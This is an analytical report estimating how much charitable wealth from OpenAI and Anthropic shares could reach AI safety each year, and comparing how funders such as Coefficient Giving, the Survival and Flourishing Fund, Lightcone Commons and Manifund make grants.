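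Much of what is publicly known about employees' preferences comes from charities that would like their money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees and expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The philosopher Peter Singer sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty, and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion partly because it expects much more money for such work. These groups have an incentive to be optimistic, and contact with a couple of employees is weak evidence about the other 5,000. But a funder as well connected as Coefficient wouldn't plan around new money for global health without some grounds, so AI safety will face real competition for these gifts.

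Early staff control almost four-fifths of the employee money, so their preferences matter far more than those of the average employee. People who joined Anthropic before mid-2024 chose a small company that presented itself as focused on safety, and many probably already knew the organisations that work on it. They should be more inclined to fund AI safety than people who joined a company on its way to a trillion-dollar valuation. But some may feel they already contribute to safety through their jobs and prefer to give to something else. Others may worry that money from Anthropic employees would make a safety group look less independent.

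AI safety groups may also benefit from Anthropic shares that aren't in any of these pools. Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in the company, and he and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from it. They haven't disclosed which non-profit holds the stake or how many shares it includes. The couple already fund more AI safety work than anyone else, so a dollar from their stake is probably more likely to go to AI safety than a dollar from the Public Benefit Fund.

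## How much of the new wealth could reach AI safety each year

At the latest prices, the OpenAI and Anthropic shares that charities own or donors have pledged are worth about $640 billion. That is roughly 350 times what funders expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, but only a small part of it will reach safety groups in any one year. A simple formula gives the amount:

**yearly AI safety funding = value of the charitable pool × share that can be sold × payout rate × share given to AI safety**

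Suppose a pool is worth $100 billion and its owners can sell half of it. If they give away 10% of that half in a year, and 20% of the gifts go to AI safety, the field gets $1 billion, or 1% of the pool. Halving any of the four factors halves the $1 billion.

Donors can give more than the formula implies. A foundation that can sell only half of its shares can still give away 10% of its total wealth by selling a fifth of that half. The second factor therefore matters most for owners who can't sell anything yet.

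### The pool and when its owners can sell

| Pool | Value | Share of total | When large sales could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | $275bn | 43% | Probably late 2027 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $165bn | 26% | Partly May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $102bn | 16% | November 2027 |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and the match | $97bn | 15% | Mostly May 2027 |
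| **Total** | **$639bn** | | |

The Anthropic values use the closing price of $121.04 on 3 December, from UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*. The OpenAI value is less certain because few investors have paid it. The company first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It then had trouble raising the rest of its $20 billion round, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*. Some investors think OpenAI may have to list at less than $1.25 trillion. If both companies lost a quarter of their value, the pool would shrink to about $480 billion.

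OpenAI had expected to go public in 2026 but now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to the same report. After a six-month lock-up, the OpenAI Foundation could start selling in the second half of 2027. The first full year in which the owners could sell nearly everything is therefore 2028.

Stock-market investors can probably absorb the sales. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its listing (Anthropic, 2026), and a separate private sale brought the total to about $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Giving away a tenth of the whole pool would mean selling about $64 billion of shares a year, which is just over half that total and less than 2% of the two companies' combined value.

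### The estimates of $37 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion

The best-known estimate of what these pools could yield appeared six months before Anthropic's listing. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three of them:

- The OpenAI Foundation's 26% of a company worth $850 billion came to about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's founders had pledged 80% of their shares. She assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which made the pledge worth about $90 billion.
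- Anthropic's employees had about $60 billion for charity. She started from an older estimate of $20–40 billion, which dated from when the company was worth $350 billion, and raised it cautiously.

If donors paid out 10% of the $370 billion total each year, they would give $37 billion a year to all causes. She considered 10% fairly conservative, because foundations pay out an average of 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%.

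Her upper figure of $100 billion assumes that both companies double in value and that donors raise their payout to 15% because they are especially worried about AI. These assumptions give $111 billion, which she rounds down. She calls both figures "target annual spend", since donors may not find enough projects they like.

The founders turned out to own closer to 9% of Anthropic than 13%, but the rise in its share price has more than made up for that. Ransohoff's three pools are now worth about $537 billion, 45% more than in May, and would provide $54 billion a year at her rate of 10% a year. The Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced after her essay, would add another $10 billion.

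TNW traced Alexander Berger's figure of $40 billion a year back to Ransohoff's calculation, so it does not independently support hers. TNW also pointed out that Berger runs the organisation likely to benefit most. But he has advised large donors for years, so his view of the inputs is still useful evidence. In a July discussion with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger put the pool at perhaps $400 billion and called a payout of around 10% "not a crazy assumption". He also warned that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests, especially in the early years.

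$40 billion is about five times what the Gates Foundation spends in a year. It is also roughly what the United States cut from foreign aid in 2025, Berger noted, so donors could spend all of it replacing that aid and give nothing to AI safety.

### How quickly rich donors give

Other rich people give away much less than 10% of their wealth a year. Bradach's *Slow Philanthropy*, an essay for the consultancy Bridgespan, reports that American households with at least $500 million give away about 1.2% of their assets a year. The rate was about the same in 2017 and 2023, though their fortunes grew a lot in between. At 1.2%, the $640 billion pool would yield $7.7 billion a year for all causes.

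Nick Allardice, who runs GiveDirectly, cites the same 1.2% as a reason to doubt that $50 billion a year will move. His doubts carry some weight because GiveDirectly hopes to receive some of the money. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes and agrees with him. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who found almost no major billionaires, apart from MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney, who had consistently spent at least 10% of their fortunes a year. Scott has given away more than $26 billion in a few years, according to Fortune (2026).

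Public promises haven't made donors give much faster. Scores of billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or at death. Bradach cites research which found that fewer than half of the signatories who have died kept the promise, and that only one living couple has fulfilled it. Estate records are patchy, so the number who kept it by the time they died or through their estates could be higher. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, doubts Ransohoff's range because of the pledge's record, but still expects a lot of new money.

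Bradach thinks many slow donors do want to give, but giving takes work and exposes them to criticism, and they face no penalty for waiting. Most spend at most a day a week on it, and some insist on approving grants as small as $10,000. Anthropic's founders may have even less time, because they are still running the company.

Many rich people do most of their charitable giving when they die. An analysis of American tax filings from 2007 found that people who left estates of more than $100 million gave about 100 times as much to charity at death as they had in an average year over the previous five years. If the founders behaved the same way, most of the money they have pledged would arrive decades after 2030.

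But 1.2% is the wrong rate for much of the pool. It describes giving from fortunes that people still own, most of which they may never have promised to give away. The OpenAI Foundation is already a charity and can't keep its shares for private use. Employees who give shares to a donor-advised fund can't take them back. The 1.2% rate fits the founders best, because they can revoke their pledge and have so far given away little of what they pledged.

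Donor-advised funds pay out much faster. *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* (Allardice and Goldberg, 2026) puts the rate at around a quarter of assets a year, though a substantial part of that only moves between these funds. Berger estimates about 20%. Reich gives an average of 15–20%, but says some people empty their accounts within a few years and others leave them untouched for life. He worries that young AI employees with demanding jobs will put off choosing charities. After subtracting transfers between funds, a reasonable guess is that 10–20% of assets reaches working charities each year.

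Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become a private foundation. It would then have to pay out at least 5% a year, or almost $14 billion at the current value of its stake. So far it has approved grants at an annual rate of only about 0.5%.

These donors could also give faster out of urgency. Reich, usually a critic of big philanthropy, argues that people who expect AI to transform the world within about ten years should spend quickly, because there may be less need for charity afterwards.

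The closest precedent is Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who share many of these beliefs. Other donors supplied a fifth of Coefficient Giving's total in 2025. If they supply the same share of its $2 billion for 2026, the couple will give about $1.6 billion, or nearly 8% of the roughly $21 billion that they and their foundation hold. That is more than six times the usual rate, although a one-off allocation to global health inflates the 2026 figure.

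Expecting transformative AI soon can also be a reason to delay giving. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder* argues that AI safety donors should invest very aggressively, because AI companies could come to own a large share of the world's wealth. The author would save most of the money to buy computing power for safety research when AI systems are improving fastest. The projected returns are enormous, and the author calls them unstable. One commenter objected that nobody could invest hundreds of billions of dollars at those rates of return. Donors who doubt the exact numbers could still decide to put off selling their investments.

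The table applies different payout rates to each pool, assuming that the owners can sell all their shares.

| Pool | Slow donors | Fast donors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $2.5bn (its $25bn pledge spread over ten years) | $27.5bn (10%) |
| Anthropic founders | $2.0bn (1.2%) | $16.5bn (10%) |
| Public Benefit Fund | $1.0bn (1%) | $10.2bn (10%) |
| Anthropic employees and the match | $4.8bn (5%) | $24.2bn (25%) |
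| **Sum, for all causes** | **$10.3bn (1.6% of the pool)** | **$78.4bn (12%)** |

The employees' gifts and the match make up only 15% of the pool but nearly half of the money in the slow case. Ransohoff's 10% is near the top of the range, and 1.2% is slightly below the bottom. An overall rate of about 5% seems a sensible middle guess for 2028.

### What share would go to AI safety

There is even less evidence about which causes these donors will support than about how quickly they will give, because nobody has published a survey of them. Climate change, another global risk, received about 2.1% of worldwide giving in 2024. At the high end, Coefficient Giving gave about 35% of its 2025 funding to AI safety, or $351 million out of roughly $1 billion for all causes.

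Coefficient is probably too optimistic a model, since Moskovitz and Tuna chose AI safety long before it was popular. Berger expects historically large increases in giving to the field, but he thinks new donors will defer to existing organisations like his well under half the time.

The LessWrong post gives the most specific guesses. Its author expects 17% of all the founders' shares and 14% of all the staff's to end up funding good AI safety work. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares, so their 17% is about 21% of what they plan to give away. The author thinks staff have pledged 65%, which makes the equivalent figure for them about 22%. These guesses count only work the author considers useful, so the percentages could be higher under a broader definition.

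The post also estimates that about 7% of Anthropic, counting all shareholders, will fund good AI safety work. That looks too high, because it assumes that staff have pledged almost 16% of the company. TechCrunch's later estimate implies that they have pledged less than 5%, even with the company's match. Correcting this lowers the 7% to about 5%.

Nearly half of the corrected total would come from early investors who care about AI safety, whose shares are not in any of the four pools. The author guesses that such people own 5% of the stock held by investors and will donate 70% of it well. At the latest price, this would be worth about $50 billion. The guess is about a handful of people, but they are the most likely of Anthropic's shareholders to give to the field.

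About 15% of the money in the four main pools might go to AI safety, based on rough guesses for each pool, weighted by size. The founders and staff might give 21%. The OpenAI Foundation might give 12.5%, if half of its money goes to AI resilience and a quarter of that half goes to model safety. The Public Benefit Fund might give 5%, since Anthropic has talked mostly about workers.

### Chuzeville's model

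Chuzeville combined all these steps in one model in July 2026. It estimates the money available for "strict" AI safety from two sources, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the main scenario, the annual amount rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when both become able to sell shares, and then stays about level until 2035.

In his model, the founders provide more of the money than the foundation does, even though the foundation's pool is nearly three times as large as theirs.

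| Source | Pool in the model | AI safety money a year | As a share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $221.5bn | $3.17bn | 1.4% |
| Anthropic founders | $78.3bn | $3.68bn | 4.7% |

The last column combines liquidity, payout and choice of cause. If the founders could sell everything and paid out 10% a year, 4.7% would mean giving almost half of the payout to strict AI safety. With a 5% payout, it would mean giving nearly all of it. Both shares are very generous compared with the guess of about a fifth in the LessWrong post. For the foundation, 1.4% would mean a 10% payout with 14% of it going to AI safety, which is much more plausible, though still far faster than its current giving.

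Other choices make the model's total too low. The main result excludes employees' gifts, which the model values at $10.9 billion but which are now worth $97 billion with the match. The model also uses July's valuations. At the latest prices, the same percentages would yield about $3.9 billion from the foundation and $7.7 billion from the founders, or $11.7 billion in total. On Chuzeville's assumptions, donors would then have more than $10 billion available for AI safety in 2028.

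Chuzeville estimates that AI safety organisations could responsibly spend only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion available in 2028, because they can't find enough suitable people fast enough. Their capacity is projected to catch up with the available money in 2033. By then, about $20 billion would have accumulated unspent, or gone into building capacity or to other causes.

The $0.92 billion is only about half of the roughly $1.85 billion that funders expect to commit in 2026, but much of the gap comes from a difference in scope. For 2025, Chuzeville counts $0.22 billion, while Manifund's rows add up to $0.57 billion, about 2.6 times as much. Dividing the $1.85 billion by 2.6 gives around $0.7 billion of strict AI safety funding in 2026.

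Even on his narrow definition, funders are committing $0.7 billion, about three-quarters of the 2028 limit of $0.92 billion, two years early. Some of this money will pay for work in later years, so actual spending is lower. But Redwood Research, Epoch AI and others will probably be using much of it in 2028. Since the field already commits this much, it should be able to spend well over $0.92 billion that year.

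### What $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion would take

The table shows the thresholds for the pool at the latest prices and at prices 25% lower. It assumes owners can sell all their shares, so the real requirements are somewhat higher.

| | Pool of $480bn | Pool of $640bn |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to all causes at a 1.2% payout | $5.8bn | $7.7bn |
| Gifts to all causes at a 10% payout | $48bn | $64bn |
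| AI safety's share needed for $1bn, at a 10% payout | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| AI safety's share needed for $10bn, at a 10% payout | 21% | 16% |
| Payout needed for $100bn, if every dollar goes to AI safety | 21% | 16% |

If donors pay out 10% a year, AI safety could raise $1 billion a year by receiving the same share of the gifts as climate does. Even if they pay out 1.2%, it would need only 13% of the gifts from the larger pool to raise that much. The new wealth could therefore keep the field above $1 billion a year even if most of the hopes for it are not met.

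At a 1.2% payout, the new pools would give less than $10 billion a year to all causes combined, so AI safety could not receive that much. At a 10% payout, $10 billion would be 16–21% of the gifts, about the share that the LessWrong post expects from Anthropic's founders and staff. So $10 billion a year for AI safety is plausible if these donors give unusually quickly and are unusually interested in the field.

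To give AI safety $100 billion in one year, donors would have to pay out at least 16% of the pool that year and give nothing to global health, curing diseases or displaced workers. If 35% of their giving went to AI safety, as at Coefficient, they would have to pay out about 45% of the pool. They could do this once, and one such year before 2030 would be enough, but they would have much less left for later years.

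The growth rates support a similar conclusion. The second row uses the LessWrong post's estimate for 2026, and the third shows the total if the less certain figures in Manifund's list are far too high.

| AI safety funding in 2026 | Yearly growth needed for $10bn in 2029 | Yearly growth needed for $100bn in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.85bn | 1.75 times | 3.8 times |
| $1.6bn | 1.84 times | 4.0 times |
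| $1.0bn | 2.15 times | 4.6 times |

The same author thinks funding has recently multiplied by about 1.6 each year and that growth may speed up. Without any speed-up, $1.85 billion would become $7.6 billion in 2029, which is close to $10 billion, but would not reach $100 billion until 2035.

Growth is unlikely to be that smooth. If funding stayed at $1.85 billion in 2027 because donors were waiting to sell their shares, it would have to multiply by 2.3 in each of the next two years to reach $10 billion, and by more than seven in each to reach $100 billion. Donors with hundreds of billions of dollars could increase their giving that quickly, but the organisations receiving the money would have to grow as fast.

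### Which factor matters most

With the middle guesses for 2028, the formula gives about $3.8 billion:

$640 billion × 80% × 5% × 15% = $3.8 billion

The 80% figure is based on the assumption that owners can sell all of the Anthropic shares and about half of the OpenAI Foundation's. In the next table, one factor changes at a time and the other three stay at their middle values.

| Factor | Low | High | AI safety funding | High result ÷ low result |
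|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the pool | $320bn | $960bn | $1.9–5.8bn | 3 |
| Share that can be sold | 57% (no OpenAI shares) | 100% | $2.7–4.8bn | 1.8 |
| Payout rate | 1.2% | 15% | $0.9–11.5bn | 12.5 |
| Share given to AI safety | 2% | 35% | $0.5–9.0bn | 17.5 |

Donors' choices affect safety funding far more than the stock market does. If the pool lost half its value, funding would fall by half, but moving from Ransohoff's 10% payout to the usual 1.2% would cut it by almost nine-tenths. An announcement that an Anthropic founder had hired grantmakers, or that the OpenAI Foundation had set a budget for model safety, would therefore be a much better guide to future funding than news about AI share prices.

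Existing funders would add to these sums. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation, they expect to commit about $1.6 billion in 2026. If they committed as much in 2028, the middle-case total for that year would be about $5.4 billion. Raising either the payout rate to 11% or AI safety's share to 33% would bring the total to $10 billion.

The factors may also move together, since rapid progress in AI would probably raise both the share prices and donors' concern about safety. This makes very high totals more likely than if the factors varied independently. But even with all four at their high values, the new wealth would provide about $50 billion a year. If 15% of the pool were given away each year and 35% of the gifts went to AI safety, the pool would have to be about $1.9 trillion, three times its current value, to provide $100 billion a year.

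## How grantmakers turn money into grants

If the middle guesses for 2028 are right, donors will have about $5.4 billion for AI safety that year, nearly three times what they expect to commit in 2026. At most large funders, paid staff decide which projects to fund by investigating one proposal at a time. This suits large grants to familiar organisations, but it is slow for new organisations and uses a lot of staff time per dollar on small requests, so several funders are trying methods that use less.

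### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees itself. Its *Grantmaking Process* describes the standard procedure before the organisation sped things up in 2026. A staff member, the investigator, talks to a promising person or group and writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they like the idea, the investigator asks the applicants what they plan to do, what could go wrong, and how they would use grants of different sizes. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicants' time. Complex or multi-year grants take four to six months.

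The investigator then writes a longer document making the case for the grant to a manager and the leadership, who usually decide within two weeks. More than 99.5% of the grants they approve go ahead, and most of the exceptions happen because the grantee asks to cancel or postpone.

Coefficient typically recommends the grant to a donor-advised fund, for example at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, instead of paying the money directly, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. The organisation holding the money does its own legal checks before paying. In 2024 the median wait from approval to payment was 22 days for American non-profits and for individuals, 40 days for non-profits abroad, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for foreign ones. An American non-profit could therefore expect its money two to four months after the investigation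 began.

After that, the investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports. When a grant is about to run out, Coefficient investigates again, this time looking mainly at what the grantee has achieved.

In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, though that does not include the time to payment. Tsimerman was also an unusual applicant. He has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so Coefficient Giving did not need to spend weeks assessing his ability.

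Grants have also become larger. Coefficient's two public lists contain 232 grants for 2025, with an average of $1.8 million. The 88 grants listed so far for 2026 average $3.3 million, or $5.8 million including three large grants that Manifund found missing from the lists. The average may fall as Coefficient publishes more small grants, but only a large number of them would bring it back to $1.8 million.

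Mistakes are easier to miss when fewer people check each grant. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff are involved in, or have close personal ties to, organisations that benefit from its grants. These ties help investigators learn things an outsider wouldn't, but they can also bias a decision. Dropping a layer of approval probably does little harm when a well-known group's grant is being renewed, but it is riskier when a new organisation's founder is a friend of the investigator.

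### How much money each person moves

Of the 119 Coefficient staff who work on grants, 43 are on teams that focus on AI. If those teams commit $1 billion in 2026, they will average about $23 million per person. At that ratio, committing $10 billion a year would take about 430 people, and $100 billion about 4,300.

Manifund also estimates how many full-time staff each funder has for AI safety, including a share of support staff. By this broader count, Coefficient has 75 people and directs about $13 million per person.

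| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | AI safety staff | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40m | 1 | $40m |
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000m | 75 | $13m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200m | 18 | $11m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20m | 2 | $10m |
| Macroscopic | $100m | 11 | $9m |
| Astralis Foundation | $100m | 12 | $8m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64m | 10, plus part-time evaluators | $6m |
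| Manifund | $8m | 2 | $4m |

Longview is closer to Coefficient in money moved per person than it looks. Ten of its staff work in its AI programme, which would come to $20 million each if the programme reached its old $200 million target, though it may not. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund moves the most per person by far. It has roughly one full-time member of staff, no open application process and very little published reporting. Manifund's grants database itemises only 9% of the money it attributes to the fund, so outsiders can't tell whether the fund works more efficiently or just does less checking.

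The amount granted per grantmaker depends heavily on what kind of grants a funder makes. Two Coefficient grantmakers, Jake Mendel and Matt MacDermott, recommended the latest Redwood Research grant, a renewal of more than $70 million, or over $35 million per person. Redwood already had managers, accounts and years of published research, so the two grantmakers could concentrate on whether it would use a bigger budget well.

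A new organisation takes much more work. Staff first have to identify a gap in the field and outline a project to fill it. Then they have to find a founder, persuade them to leave a good job, and help with the launch. The first grant might still be only a million or two.

The estimate that it would take 430 grantmakers to give out $10 billion is therefore rough. Coefficient made 232 grants in 2025, about five for each of its current AI grant staff. If each person kept making five grants a year and the average grant grew to $20 million, 100 people could give out $10 billion.

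### Is AI safety short of grantmakers?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who helps lead AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, argued in a recruitment post that a shortage of people rather than money was holding the field back. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers could find and vet projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

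Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to make them sound important, but Coefficient's actions partly support what he said. It had closed a call for proposals so that staff could spend more time creating new organisations, and it extended its application deadline because too few people had applied. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says the field will need dozens of new grantmakers.

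One commenter, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The fund hires part-time evaluators who look into applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that Coefficient should be able to do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

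Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can lack money for several reasons:

- It wants funders other than Coefficient, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do something useful with more money, but not useful enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It had a grant recently, and Coefficient can't reopen every case every few months.
- It is waiting for a renewal that nobody has had time to investigate.

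He added that most of the new staff time would probably go to strategy and starting organisations, which part-time evaluators don't do because they respond to applications.

This is a good answer for new organisations, but a weaker one for the groups in the queue, which could have had a quick top-up while they waited. Coefficient seems to have adopted a similar view by the autumn. In August alone it committed about $8 million for each of its AI grant staff. Some of the people it recruited in the spring may have started by then, but simpler approvals and bigger grants probably explain most of the increase. Much of the shortage in May therefore came from the old procedure.

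In an earlier comment, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, agreed that a lack of staff had held back his team's grantmaking. But when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund, so extra grantmakers would have had to create more of them.

Hiring also can't keep up if the money grows fast enough. If each person handles a fixed amount, granting ten times the money takes ten times the staff. Coefficient would have to more than double its AI teams every year to have 430 people by 2029. Muehlhauser says recent graduates can do well as grantmakers, but Coefficient can take on only a limited number before it needs more experienced managers.

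In September, Coefficient still said a shortage of staff time was the main limit on its impact and that it was hiring aggressively. Five weeks later, its careers page listed no open roles, so good candidates who wanted to direct $30 million a year in grants could register their interest but not apply for a specific job. Coefficient may have filled its posts, or it may have had too few managers to take on more people.

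### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines the opinions of several part-time evaluators instead of relying on permanent staff. Its method is called the S-process, short for "Simulation Process" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). Mowshowitz, who had taken part in four rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that every evaluator draws a curve for each project, showing how much good the next dollar would do. The curve slopes down because a group usually spends its first $100,000 on more valuable things than its fifth $100,000. The evaluators then take turns giving money to whichever project would do the most good with the next dollar, according to their own curves.

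Suppose an evaluator scores the first dollar to project A at 10 and the first dollar to project B at 6, and each project's score falls by 2 for every $100,000 it receives. The first $200,000 goes to A, which lowers its score to 6, the same as B's. After that, the two projects share the money equally. If the evaluator has $400,000 to allocate, A gets $300,000 and B gets $100,000.

The donors decide how much to rely on each evaluator. An evaluator who argues well for an unusual proposal can get it funded without convincing the others, which would be hard to do if a committee voted on grants.

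The grants in the 2026 main round averaged about $550,000, and its twelve evaluators directed more than $5 million each. Mowshowitz reports that the fund expects each evaluator to work about 30 hours, and that more than 200 applications remained after a first filter. An evaluator who looked at them all in 30 hours would have had about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz spends more time than the fund expects, sometimes several times more, and says the process was "clearly breaking down".

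Another evaluator was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal*, calling the round slow and unpleasant for both applicants and evaluators. The evaluator still thought the grants achieved more than half of what a better system could have with the same money. Both critics know the round well because they took part in it, but neither had an independent measure of how good the grants were.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its 2026 grant round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. The amounts were hard to predict. The round had three tracks, each a group of evaluators with different priorities. *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated $10–20 million for the main track. Manifund reports that this track recommended $13.49 million, but the "freedom" track, which expected $2–4 million, recommended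 $31.22 million.

There was also a dispute over who had the final say. Ethan Ashkie, who heads the company that runs the process, admitted it had caused confusion and delays, and that his company had declined to handle some grants the evaluators recommended. The company consulted nine outside organisations about 30–35 disputed proposals. It later said earlier messages had wrongly described this panel as able to veto grants. In October the fund withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements. Grants therefore depended on more than the evaluators' numbers, and applicants couldn't easily tell what else counted.

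### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, set up Lightcone Commons to fix some of these problems. His launch post reduces the system to two rules: donors fund what they value most, and donors who want to fund the same thing share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

For example, one donor might have $8 million to give and another $2 million. The larger donor wants a project to get up to $150,000, and the smaller wants it to get up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 four to one, paying $80,000 and $20,000, and the larger donor pays the other $50,000 alone. Neither can save money by waiting for the other to pay, as donors often try to do when several like the same project.

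Donors can also rank evaluators and let them choose projects. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) estimated that a donor needs two or three hours per round if they bring an evaluator they trust, about ten hours to choose among unfamiliar evaluators, and about 50 to pick projects directly. Delegating could appeal to Anthropic employees with a lot of stock and little free time.

Evaluators don't have to look at every application, so they can stick to subjects they know. They need at least 40–50 hours to get started and 20–30 hours for each round. Nobody can veto a grant that someone else wants to make. Donors who lock in their gifts must pay within two months, or Habryka bans them from later rounds.

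A donor can give selected people a budget for immediate grants, so that urgent projects don't have to wait for the next funding round. If one of these people gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award refills that person's budget and the project gets the remaining $40,000.

The platform charges donors 3%, and evaluators get another 2% of the money they direct, with discounts for large donors. If the first round raises the expected $45 million, the 15 evaluators would share at most $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. The 2% fee gives capable people a reason to take part, but it also rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, whether or not their grants turn out well.

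It is too early to judge the results. Lightcone Commons had published no list of grants by 1 November, though at least one recipient had announced an award. It now hopes to hold a round every month. At $45 million a round, it would distribute $540 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient and the other established funders expect to commit in 2026.

### Regranting and small grants

Regranting spreads grant decisions among more people, each with their own budget. Manifund (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional's last $100,000, because everyone knows a few good opportunities that others have missed. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, or about $150,000 each.

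Manifund's best example of regranting is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. It later merged into Resolution, which Coefficient gave $160 million. Manifund calculates that if the early grants had been an investment, they would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. This calculation treats Coefficient's grant as a profit, but the grant shows only that Coefficient liked the team, and nobody knows yet how much Resolution will achieve.

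Other early grants have produced more visible results. In January 2024 a regrantor gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate to build a set of about 3,600 questions on dangerous knowledge. Researchers now use the set as a standard test of methods for making AI models forget such knowledge. A $25,000 grant paid for six months' work by Joseph Bloom, who now leads research on model transparency at Britain's AI Security Institute. Manifund chose these successes in hindsight, though its *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (2025) also discusses grants that were a poor fit.

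A regrantor can decide in days because they don't have to convince anyone else. Manifund publishes the reasons for each grant, so outsiders can criticise a bad decision, but usually only after it has been made.

BlueDot Impact makes small grants very quickly. Applying for a rapid grant of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides in five days on average. Its career transition grants, of up to $200,000, take 12 days. Rapid grants average about $3,000, so BlueDot can afford for some to fail.

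Sorting applications takes a lot of work when a small fund attracts many applicants. The funding platform grantmaking.ai, part of Manifund, received 581 applications for a share of $1 million in 2026. It screened out 143, its reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received about $30,000 each.

If screening out a weak application took 15 minutes and reviewing each of the others took two hours, the round would have used about 910 hours, or half a working year. At that rate, one full-time reviewer would move about $2 million a year, less than a tenth of what each of Coefficient's AI grantmakers moves. These times are guesses, but even a reviewer who worked twice as fast would move less than a fifth as much as a Coefficient grantmaker.

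The round is also evidence against a general shortage of grantmakers, because money was still the limit for small projects. Reviewers endorsed at least 58 projects that got nothing, and funding them at the same average grant size would have cost only about $1.8 million more.

### Prizes and investment

Prizes avoid some of this sorting because donors pay for results instead of plans. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for AI companies that start inspecting each other's security under independent supervision, for example to check whether a model could escape a test environment. The donors will have to judge whether the inspection was thorough enough to deserve the money, but they don't have to guess beforehand which company is most likely to agree.

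Lightcone Infrastructure's Corrigibility Research Fund has tried prizes on a much smaller scale. (Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.) The fund had awarded $75,000 for existing work by the end of September. It also ran an ordinary grant round by email, in which eight of more than 100 applicants received a total of $132,000.

Prizes can draw in far more money than the donor offers. The $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight led teams to spend more than $100 million. Everyone could agree on whether a spacecraft had reached space twice in two weeks, but no similar test exists for whether an advanced AI system is safe. A badly chosen target could reward work that only looks good on the test. Contestants also have to support themselves until the prize is awarded, which favours companies and established laboratories.

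Donors can also promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, as governments and the Gates Foundation did in 2007 with $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines. This could work for secure computing centres or tools for testing AI models, since a buyer can specify what the product must do. Such a contract would be much harder to write for basic research on why models deceive people.

Investment is easier to expand because companies can get more money from customers and other investors. Manifund and Lightcone Infrastructure (2026) ran a 12-week programme in Berkeley that offered each start-up $100,000 in return for a right to future shares. Halcyon Futures, which helps start organisations in AI safety and security, usually invests up to $5 million in a company, but sometimes much more. Coefficient expects its investments in AI and biosecurity companies to reach hundreds of millions of dollars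 before the end of 2027, according to a charity that receives the shares.

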